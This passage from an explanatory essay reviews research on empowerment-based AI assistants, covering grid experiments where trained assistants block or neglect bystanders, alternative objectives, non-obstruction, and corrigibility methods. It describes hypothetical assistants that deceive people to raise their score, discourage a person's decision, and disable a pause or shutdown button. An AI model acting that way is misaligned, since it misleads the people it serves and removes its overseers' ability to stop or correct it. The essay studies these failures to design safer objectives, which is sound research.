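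The formal version also overcounts lasting losses, because it measures each loss over the bystander's whole future and then adds up the losses from every step. Suppose a bystander is stuck behind a gate and has no influence. The reference assistant would never open the gate. The trained assistant opens it at the first step, and from then on it helps the user in a way that leaves the bystander with 1 bit per step. With the gate already open, the reference assistant would have left them with 2.

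With γ at 0.9, the bystander ends up with 9 bits in total instead of 0. But the theorem's calculation includes a loss of 10 bits at every step after the first, for a discounted total of 90, and a gain of only 9 from opening the gate. The theorem therefore wrongly implies that the assistant has disempowered the bystander. This error doesn't affect the experiments, because they don't rely on the theorem.

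### What happened on the grids

The experiments use Disempower-Grid, a set of small simulated worlds with a user, a bystander, an assistant and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal square, earn a point for reaching it, and then get a new goal somewhere else. The assistant can't see either person's goal.

For the revised version, Yang and colleagues generated 100 random layouts on a five-by-five grid for each of four levels of assistant capability. At two levels, the assistant had a body and could move only the boxes next to it. It could push and pull at one of these levels and only push at the other. At the remaining two levels, the assistant had no body and could move any box, and at one of them it could also freeze the bystander for three steps. At each level, they compared an assistant that maximized the user's effective empowerment with one that inferred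 the user's goal.

| What the assistant could do | Layouts where empowerment harmed the bystander | Layouts where goal inference harmed the bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Move the boxes next to it (two versions) | 43% and 56% | 49% and 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

An assistant that maximized empowerment harmed the bystander in a quarter to a little over half of the layouts, which is a lot given that it had nothing to gain from the harm itself. But goal inference did no better at any level. The gaps of five or six points in the first row may be due to chance, but the gaps in the other two rows are too large for that. The percentages count layouts, so they don't show how much influence the bystander lost.

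The two methods differed most when the assistant could freeze people. In this test, that ability made the assistant safer for the bystander with one objective and much more dangerous with the other. Yang and colleagues attribute such differences to the assistant's objective, since they can appear even when the layouts are the same. Freezing a bystander who might cross the user's path helps the user reach a particular square sooner, so an assistant that thinks it knows the goal often has a reason to do it. Freezing the bystander probably does less to widen the range of places the user could reach in the next few steps, which depends mostly on the boxes.

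Recordings show the trained assistants both blocking and neglecting the bystander. They block the bystander by putting a box in their way while making room for the user. They neglect the bystander by leaving them stuck, because freeing them would not help the user. Both can happen even when the two people's goals don't conflict.

The first version has a clear example of blocking. The user starts trapped in a corner, and the bystander needs to leave a narrow hallway. The assistant pushes a box to the right, which gives the user more room but closes off the hallway. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside. It could also have pulled the box back later, but never did, because the bystander's position didn't affect its reward.

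When the assistant was restricted to pushing boxes and couldn't pull them, it helped the user less but still harmed the bystander about as much.

### How the earlier results differ

The first version makes empowerment look worse. Yang and colleagues tried 110 variations of the hallway example, and the assistant that maximized empowerment harmed the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway and kept the assistant from pushing the box across. But all 110 used the same walls, boxes and starting positions, which the researchers had designed by hand to include a bottleneck. The random layouts are therefore a better guide to how often such harm occurs.

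The two versions also give different impressions of freezing. In the first version, an assistant that maximized empowerment learned to freeze the bystander in one hand-designed layout, and did so more often as training went on. In the random layouts, however, such an assistant harmed the bystander less often than any other assistant did. Maximizing empowerment can therefore lead an assistant to disable other people, as the light switch example would suggest, but it didn't do so regularly on these grids.

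The first version concluded that its results challenged the assumption that objectives without goals are inherently safer than objectives with goals. Given the comparison with goal inference, the more natural conclusion is that helping one person can harm others under either approach, which fits the new title.

All of these bystanders were programs. In the first version of the experiments, they learned their behavior before the assistant's training began and didn't change it afterwards. In the revised experiments, they followed routes from a standard path-finding algorithm. A real bystander could complain, move the box or ask the user to call off the robot, so the harm might not last as long in a home as it did in the simulations. The difference would be smaller if the bystander were a patient in bed or didn't know that an assistant was responsible.

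The measure of influence was also narrow. It covered only the next three steps, and crossing the grid takes four, so it might not register a blocked exit on the far side until the bystander came closer. To estimate influence, Yang and colleagues varied only a person's first action and had everyone else move at random, although their definition of effective empowerment requires people's actual behaviour.

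Finally, the random layouts treated the two people differently. Boxes could trap the user at the start, but none stood in the bystander's path. The user therefore had a lot to gain from moving boxes, and the bystander had more to lose. If both people started out trapped, an assistant might free them together more often.

### Adding the bystander to the objective

An obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximize the sum of the two people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues call this joint empowerment and trace it to *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020). In that paper, the agents also received a reward for the task, because empowerment alone encourages them to react to one another even when reacting isn't useful. The assistant on the grids received no task reward.

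Yang and colleagues tested joint empowerment on the 106 hallway layouts where the original objective had harmed the bystander. They report that it increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. An appendix counts 51 layouts with an increase, which is 48%, so they may have swapped the two groups. Where the bystander's empowerment increased, it was only about 2% higher than with a random assistant.

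The bystander also earned more reward than under the original objective, which suggests that their loss of influence had kept them from getting something they wanted. The user earned less, but in the original hallway example the user was still better off than with a random assistant.

*When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), a short conference abstract, presents this kind of remedy more favourably. It describes extensions of empowerment that let an assistant "empower one person without harming another". This roughly matches the hallway test results for the bystander, but it leaves out the loss to the user.

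Empowering one person may harm others less where there is more room. In *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof (2020) trained a robot to cross a space with five simulated people in it. Its reward combined progress towards its destination with the empowerment of the people nearby.

| | People's average travel time | Robot's travel time |
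|---|---|---|
| Robot rewarded for people's empowerment | 9.1 seconds | 10.9 seconds |
| Best rival robot, with no such reward | 10.7 seconds | 10.6 seconds |

People saved 1.6 seconds and the robot lost 0.3. People took the same time as when they couldn't see the robot and so never had to avoid it. Thirty real people, each steering one of the simulated pedestrians, also rated this robot the most social of the three they tried. But a robot loses almost nothing by waiting for someone to pass. This robot also had no user whose interests competed with those of the people around it, and no part of the space was as narrow as the hallway.

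### Whose empowerment should count?

An assistant that maximizes the sum of the user's and a bystander's empowerment can still harm the bystander. If an action raises the user's empowerment from 1 bit to 3 and lowers the bystander's from 1 bit to 0, the sum rises from 2 to 3, so the assistant will take away all of the bystander's influence. It would refuse only if the designer weighted the bystander's empowerment more than twice as heavily as the user's.

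A designer can also use the same mathematics to produce an enemy instead of a helper, by giving the other person's empowerment a negative weight. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018) describes computer-game characters that act to increase their own empowerment and reduce the player's, which is meant to make them good opponents.

The weights would serve the user's own goals only if they reflected how much the user cares about each person. Suppose joint empowerment lowers a father's reward by 2 points and raises his daughter's by 5. If he values each of her points at half of one of his own, he gains half a point overall. If the bystander is instead a stranger whose points he values at a tenth of his own, he loses 1.5 points overall. The assistant can't tell these cases apart by measuring anyone's influence, so it has to know something about what the user wants.

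A stranger also has a claim not to be shut in a hallway, whether or not the user cares. A designer could take bystanders into account for that reason alone, but would have to accept that the assistant will sometimes do less for its user. Yang and colleagues point out that the assistant would also need to know what actions are available to every bystander. That would be hard for a robot in a hospital corridor, where new people arrive all the time. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* addresses the larger problem of how to divide power fairly among many people over time.

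## Can the objective be changed to avoid these harms?

Joint empowerment changes only whose influence the assistant counts. Other proposals would have the assistant count the goals a person can reach, consider both the person's options and what it learns about their goal, avoid making the person worse off under any of the goals they might plausibly have, or let the person decide when to give up options.

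### Counting goals instead of outcomes

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham replace empowerment with a measure of how many goals a person could achieve. The calculation has four steps:

1. The designer lists the goals a person might have. Each goal is a set of states, such as all those in which the person is in the kitchen at noon, and the person achieves it by reaching any state in the set.
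2. For each goal, the assistant estimates the chance that a person who had that goal would reach it. The estimate allows for habits, mistakes and wrong beliefs about what others will do.
3. The assistant raises each chance to a power ζ, which is greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham use 2 in their experiment.
4. It adds up the results and takes the logarithm to base 2.

Call the result the person's goal score:

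goal score = log₂ (sum, over possible goals, of (chance of reaching the goal)^ζ)

Someone who can reach any of four rooms with certainty has a goal score of 2 bits, the same as their empowerment. Heitzig and Potham proved an upper limit on empowerment for a single decision. The goal score equals that limit when ζ = 1, each goal is a single state and the person always chooses the best action.

Setting ζ above 1 rewards reliability. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes gets a sum of 1 + 1 = 2, which is a goal score of 1 bit. Suppose instead that they choose which of two coins to toss, and the four possible results are all different. Each result has at most a 50% chance, so the sum is 4 × (1/2)^ζ, which is below 2 whenever ζ is above 1. With ζ = 2, the sum is 1, so the goal score is 0 bits. Empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, because the result always shows which option the person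 chose.

But the exponent also brings back an earlier mistake, in which the assistant closes off two of four rooms to make the other two perfectly accessible. With ζ = 2, two perfect doors give a sum of 2, while four doors that each work 55% of the time give only 1.21. The assistant does this for any ζ above about 1.16. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, August 2026) makes this preference an axiom. If one goal becomes harder to reach and an easier one becomes easier by the same amount, the score must rise, even though the change is bad for anyone whose goal is the harder one.

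An objective that allows for the person's mistakes works better. The person with β = 3 who did badly with a menu of 100 items has a goal score of 1.51 bits with that menu and 1.60 bits with a menu of four. The goal score is highest with roughly (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) items, which is 19 here. But with 19 items the person gets what they want only 53% of the time, compared with 87% with four, so someone whose item was already on the shorter menu would still be worse off.

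Counting goals doesn't by itself solve the problem of worthless options. If the designer lists each of the 64 switch patterns as a goal, the switch room scores 6 bits and the clinic scores 1. If the designer lists only having the treatment and going without it, the switch room scores 0 and the assistant takes the person to the clinic. The result now depends on which goals are listed, just as it depended before on which variables were chosen.

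*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* recognizes that such a list can distort the score because some goals come in many more variations than others. It suggests avoiding a list by making every state a goal, but that would count all 64 patterns again. Another of its axioms requires the score to depend only on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are. This is close to Pattanaik and Xu's axiom that any two menus with one item offer the same freedom.

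The measure also scores doors X and Y exactly as empowerment does, so the assistant opens X no matter how many people want the room behind Y.

### Why the assistant ties its own hands

An assistant that maximizes the goal score has a reason to make promises. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* illustrates this with a robot that can do task A or task B for a person who has two buttons and wants one of the tasks done.

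| What the robot does | Sum with ζ = 2 | Goal score |
|---|---|---|
| Does task A without asking | 1 | 0 |
| Plans to respond to the buttons, but doesn't say how | 0.5 | −1 bit |
| Commits to doing A for button 1 and B for button 2 | 2 | 1 bit |

In the second row, the robot assumes the person expects the worst from any action the robot hasn't ruled out. Both buttons then look equally bad, so the person presses one at random and gets the right task half the time. A commitment takes away some of the robot's options, which makes its behaviour predictable enough for the person to use. The last row assumes the person never presses the wrong button. Empowerment is 1 bit with or without the commitment, because the buttons have different effects whether or not the person knows those effects.

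By the same logic, the assistant has a reason to label unmarked doors and, if arriving early is on its list of goals, to tell a commuter which route is quickest. However, this logic applies to the assistant's commitments and not to the person's, so someone who locks up their savings still has fewer goals within reach next week.

Since people's beliefs affect the score, the assistant may also have a reason to deceive them. Heitzig and Potham describe two people who can each cooperate or defect. When each knows what the other will do, one defects and is certain to reach their goal, while the other cooperates and has a one-in-three chance. If the assistant falsely convinces each that the other will defect, both cooperate, each has a three-in-four chance, and the assistant scores higher. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for differences between what people expect each other to do and what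 they do.

### Sharing power between people and over time

The 2025 objective already combined the scores of many people, and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* derives the formulas from axioms. It adds up a shortfall for each person:

shortfall = 2^(−ξ × goal score)

The assistant tries to keep the total shortfall low. With ξ = 1, the shortfall is 1 for a person with 0 bits of power, 1/2 for a person with 1 bit and 1/8 for a person with 3 bits. Giving more power to someone who already has a lot therefore reduces the total only slightly.

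The assistant now refuses to raise the user from 1 bit to 3 when doing so drops the bystander from 1 bit to 0, because the total shortfall would rise from 1 to 1.125. But this protection depends on how many people gain. If two users each rise from 1 bit to 3 at the bystander's expense, the total falls from 1.5 to 1.25 and the assistant accepts. To protect one person's last bit against any gain by a million others, ξ would have to be about 20.

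The assistant then adds up these totals over time, with a discount for later steps. It also prefers a steady level of power. Two days with 2 bits each give shortfalls of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, while a day with 4 bits followed by a day with none gives about 1.06. A plain sum of bits would treat the two cases alike. Preferring steady power guards against assistants that give people a burst of choice and then leave them helpless, but it also counts against commitments, which often take someone from many options to few.

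In another of Heitzig and Potham's worked models, the robot asks for confirmation before obeying. If a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time and has a discount factor of 0.99, the robot asks once whether they are sure, which cuts the chance of ending up with the wrong task to about 1%. In the 2025 paper, the robot asked twice because the formula left out part of the delay from the extra questions. Heitzig and Potham also expect the robot to follow social norms and share resources fairly, but in the 2026 paper they offer this as a hypothesis without formal analysis.

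There is little experimental evidence. In the 2025 paper, a robot on a small grid learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of a simulated person's way in all five training runs. The 2026 paper is purely theoretical.

### Does using up options still count as a loss?

The person's goal score depends on what the assistant will do next, as the hall with four locking doors shows. In the 2026 version, with a discount factor of 0.9, a goal counts for 1 if the person has reached it, 0.9 if it is one step away and 0.81 if it is two steps away. Every state must belong to some goal, so being in the hall is also a goal. With ζ = 2, the person's score is 2.08 bits in the hall and 0 in a room that stays locked. But if the assistant is about to carry them back to the hall, their score in the room is 1.92 bits, because the other rooms are only two steps away.

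Suppose the person always wants the same room, the assistant also uses a discount factor of 0.9, and the remaining settings are all 1.

| What the assistant does | Person's points | Total shortfall (the assistant wants this low) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them in the locked room | 9.0 | 9.2 |
| Props the door open | 9.0 | 2.6 |
| Carries them back after each visit | 4.7 | 2.5 |

The assistant still does best by carrying the person back out of the room. A goal counts as achieved as soon as the person reaches it, so removing them afterward doesn't count as a loss. Propping the door open is nearly as good by the assistant's measure, but many commitments have no equivalent option.

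A designer could avoid endless carrying by defining goals in terms of where the person is at a fixed time, such as six o'clock. The assistant would then have to let them into a room eventually, but it would gain by keeping the choice open until just before six. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* similarly describes a robot that delays irreversible actions but finally obeys, because otherwise the person would never have had a choice. In the worked model, however, the robot commits in advance to obeying after a certain number of confirmations. A robot that could reconsider at every step might always find a reason to wait.

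Heitzig and Potham want the robot to choose as a Boltzmann-rational person does, favoring actions that score higher on its objective but not always taking the best one. They expect any measure of power to miss something important, and full maximization could push whatever it misses to an extreme. Choosing this way also lets the robot try new actions and improve its model of the world.

This helps when the scores are close. If the assistant chooses once among the three policies in the table, with the same softness as in the 2025 experiment, it props the door open about 44% of the time. But if it can only carry the person back or leave them in the locked room, it leaves them there about one time in 700. Softness doesn't correct an objective that strongly favours the wrong action, and it can also cause accidents. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* points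 out that a soft robot with access to a switch that destroys the world has some chance of flipping it.

The paternalism also remains. The same paper gives the example of a robot deciding whether to give someone a pill that would put them in a permanent coma. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a person who could otherwise reach the equivalent of 100 goals, the robot provides the pill only if the chance of their taking it is below about one in a million at each step. The person's reasons for wanting the pill make no difference, so the climber and the patient who refuses dialysis would get much the same treatment as before.

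### Combining options with what the assistant learns

The Lunar Lander copilot is close to the hybrid of empowerment and goal inference that Du and colleagues suggested. Its landing reward encouraged it to infer the player's destination from their commands, and the empowerment bonus was added to that reward. Players landed more often with the bonus, which suggests that empowerment and goal inference can work together. But the copilot combined them in fixed proportions and never had to decide which to rely on.

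The simplest rule is for the assistant to help with the inferred goal when it is confident in that inference and to preserve the person's options otherwise. This rule fails when the assistant is confidently wrong, which may happen if the person's true goal is missing from its list of possible goals. Du and colleagues' robot would then need some other sign of trouble, such as the person no longer making progress.

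*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* suggests weighting each goal in the goal score by its current probability, rather than equally, and updating the weights as the assistant watches the person. The assistant would simply preserve options when it had no evidence about the person's goals, and would gradually become an ordinary goal-inferring assistant as it gathered more.

This solves the problem of doors X and Y. The weighted sum is 1 − p for X and p for Y, so the assistant opens Y whenever p is above one half. It can also deal with the switches. If the assistant assigns a total probability of 1% to the person wanting some particular pattern, adding a seventh switch only divides that 1% among more patterns. But if the designer starts by giving equal weight to the treatment and to each pattern, nearly all the weight goes to the switches.

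In the hall, the assistant can now learn to leave people alone. If we keep the earlier settings, put no weight on the hall itself, and assume the person makes no further mistakes, the assistant leaves them in the locked room once it is about 88% sure that they want to be there. If the person picks the right room 87% of the time, their first choice would leave the assistant just short of that threshold. It would carry them back once, which is a mild nuisance much like a request for confirmation, and become about 99% sure when they chose the same room again.

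The hard part is deciding how quickly the assistant should forget what it has learned about a person's goals. Heitzig and Potham propose that it unlearn as well as learn, because people's goals change. Forgetting would help the person on Du and colleagues' grid who is waiting beside a block that covers their goal. As the robot became less sure of its wrong guess, it would have more reason to clear the square. But someone sitting contentedly in a locked room gives the assistant no new evidence either, and if its confidence fell below 88%, it would carry them out again. Both people stay still, so the assistant can't tell them apart by their behavior alone.

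The 2026 paper also mentions using power as a constraint. The assistant would infer the person's goal and help with it, but only through actions that weren't expected to lower people's long-term power. If both X and Y start out closed, the constraint allows opening either one, so the assistant can choose the one the person more likely wants. The constraint doesn't help in the hall, because entering a room that locks reduces the person's power. The assistant couldn't help them enter, however sure it was that they wanted to.

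### Leaving no plausible goal worse off

A condition called *non-obstruction* requires that, for every goal in a chosen set, the person can do at least as well with the assistant switched on as with it switched off. Because the condition applies to each goal separately, the average value the person can attain doesn't fall either, whatever probabilities one assigns to the goals in the set. The designer therefore has to list the goals but doesn't have to estimate how likely each one is.

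In the hall example, non-obstruction rules out carrying people back, because that leaves those who want to stay worse off than they would be without the assistant. It also rules out keeping the climber at home if climbing is one of the listed goals.

The condition allows some restrictions if the person asks for them. A recovering alcoholic may ask the assistant to hide his whisky. If his goal were to drink, he wouldn't have asked and would still have the bottle, so the assistant obstructs neither the goal of staying sober nor the goal of drinking. The comparison takes into account how the person would behave with each goal. The condition doesn't settle what the assistant should do if the same man asks for the bottle back that evening.

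Doing nothing also satisfies non-obstruction. If X and Y are both closed when the assistant is off, the assistant may open either one or neither. If the sick person would otherwise get no help, taking them to the switches also satisfies non-obstruction. Taking them there obstructs them only if they would have reached the clinic without the assistant, for example if a neighbour would have driven them. Non-obstruction therefore limits what an assistant may do, but the assistant needs some other reason to be useful.

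Whether an assistant passes can depend heavily on what would happen if it were off. If that would be terrible, a harmful assistant passes as long as it does even slightly less damage. The comparison also uses actual results, so a well-meaning assistant fails if it accidentally causes a disaster.

Critics have objected that the condition forbids good trades. Suppose a person may turn out to want either P or Q, and their current plan serves Q perfectly but P only 40% as well as it could. The assistant knows of a plan that serves P almost perfectly and Q 99% as well as it could. If telling the person would lead them to adopt this plan, the assistant must keep quiet, because their prospects for Q would fall by 1%. Allowing a small loss on each goal, such as 2%, fixes this example. But a fixed allowance is arbitrary, since 2% of a person's chance of surviving an operation matters more than 2%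 of their chance of finding a parking space.

Another difficulty is predicting how well people would pursue each goal. An assistant that overestimates their ability could leave them with a plan that works only if they make no mistakes, and still judge them no worse off. Non-obstruction began as a way of thinking about what we want from AI systems rather than as a rule to program into them, so it includes no method for making these predictions.

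The choice of goals matters as much as the baseline. If the list of goals is too short, the assistant may ruin something the person cares about. But adding too many goals leaves it hardly able to do anything, because almost any action makes some strange goal harder to achieve. For example, moving a block out of someone's way obstructs the goal of keeping the block where it was. Limiting the list to "plausible" goals excludes such goals, but someone has to decide which ones are plausible.

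### Letting the person decide

The most direct remedy for blocked commitments is to let the person give up options whenever they choose. The assistant would enlarge their options by default, but if they said they wanted to stay in the room, have the child or spend the savings, it would stop counting the lost options against that choice.

Requiring an assistant to obey the person isn't enough if it still maximizes their options. In the hall, the person's decision to stay would wipe out most of the assistant's score, so the assistant would have a reason to keep them from announcing it. It could distract them, exaggerate the drawbacks of the room or keep asking whether they were sure. The person's permission has to change the assistant's objective, and the assistant must have no reason to prevent them from giving it.

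Researchers face the same problem when they want AI systems to accept shutdown or a change of goals. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes how to construct goals that allow such updates. During training, the method rewards each action by how well it would have served the original goal if the system had rejected updates, so the system gains nothing by preventing one. In tests on simple navigation puzzles and with language models that write code, systems with these goals accepted shutdown and goal changes, and still performed well when no updates came.

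One could treat "let me stay here" as an update of this kind. The assistant would judge its earlier actions as if the person would keep their options open, so it would gain nothing by discouraging the request. This extends the method, and the reported tests didn't involve a person giving up options.

The person also has to be able to stop the assistant. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* shows why that right can't be just one more option for the assistant to weigh. In one example, the robot's help raises the person's goal score from 90 bits to 100. The robot leaves its pause button working only if it expects the person to press it less than about once every 11 steps, and it usually disables a button that would destroy the robot.

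A pause button is also useless to someone who doesn't know that anything is wrong. The assistant has to keep people informed enough to notice when they should intervene, and obey them when they do. For an irreversible choice, it should explain the consequences and check that the request wasn't a mistake. How often it checks should depend on how often people make such mistakes, not on how much the assistant would gain from a delay.

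People who change their minds are harder for an assistant to help. Someone who asks it to lock up their savings in January may ask for them back in March, and they have the authority to make both requests. The assistant could ask in January how to handle a later request to withdraw the money. The person might choose a one-week wait for any withdrawal, except in a medical emergency. The assistant would then enforce a rule the person made, rather than its own view of how many options they should have.

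This remedy does little for people who can't make or express a decision, such as small children and unconscious patients. For them, someone else has to judge which options to protect. Most other people can also tell the assistant that they want the room behind Y or a trip to the clinic, and then it doesn't need to count options.
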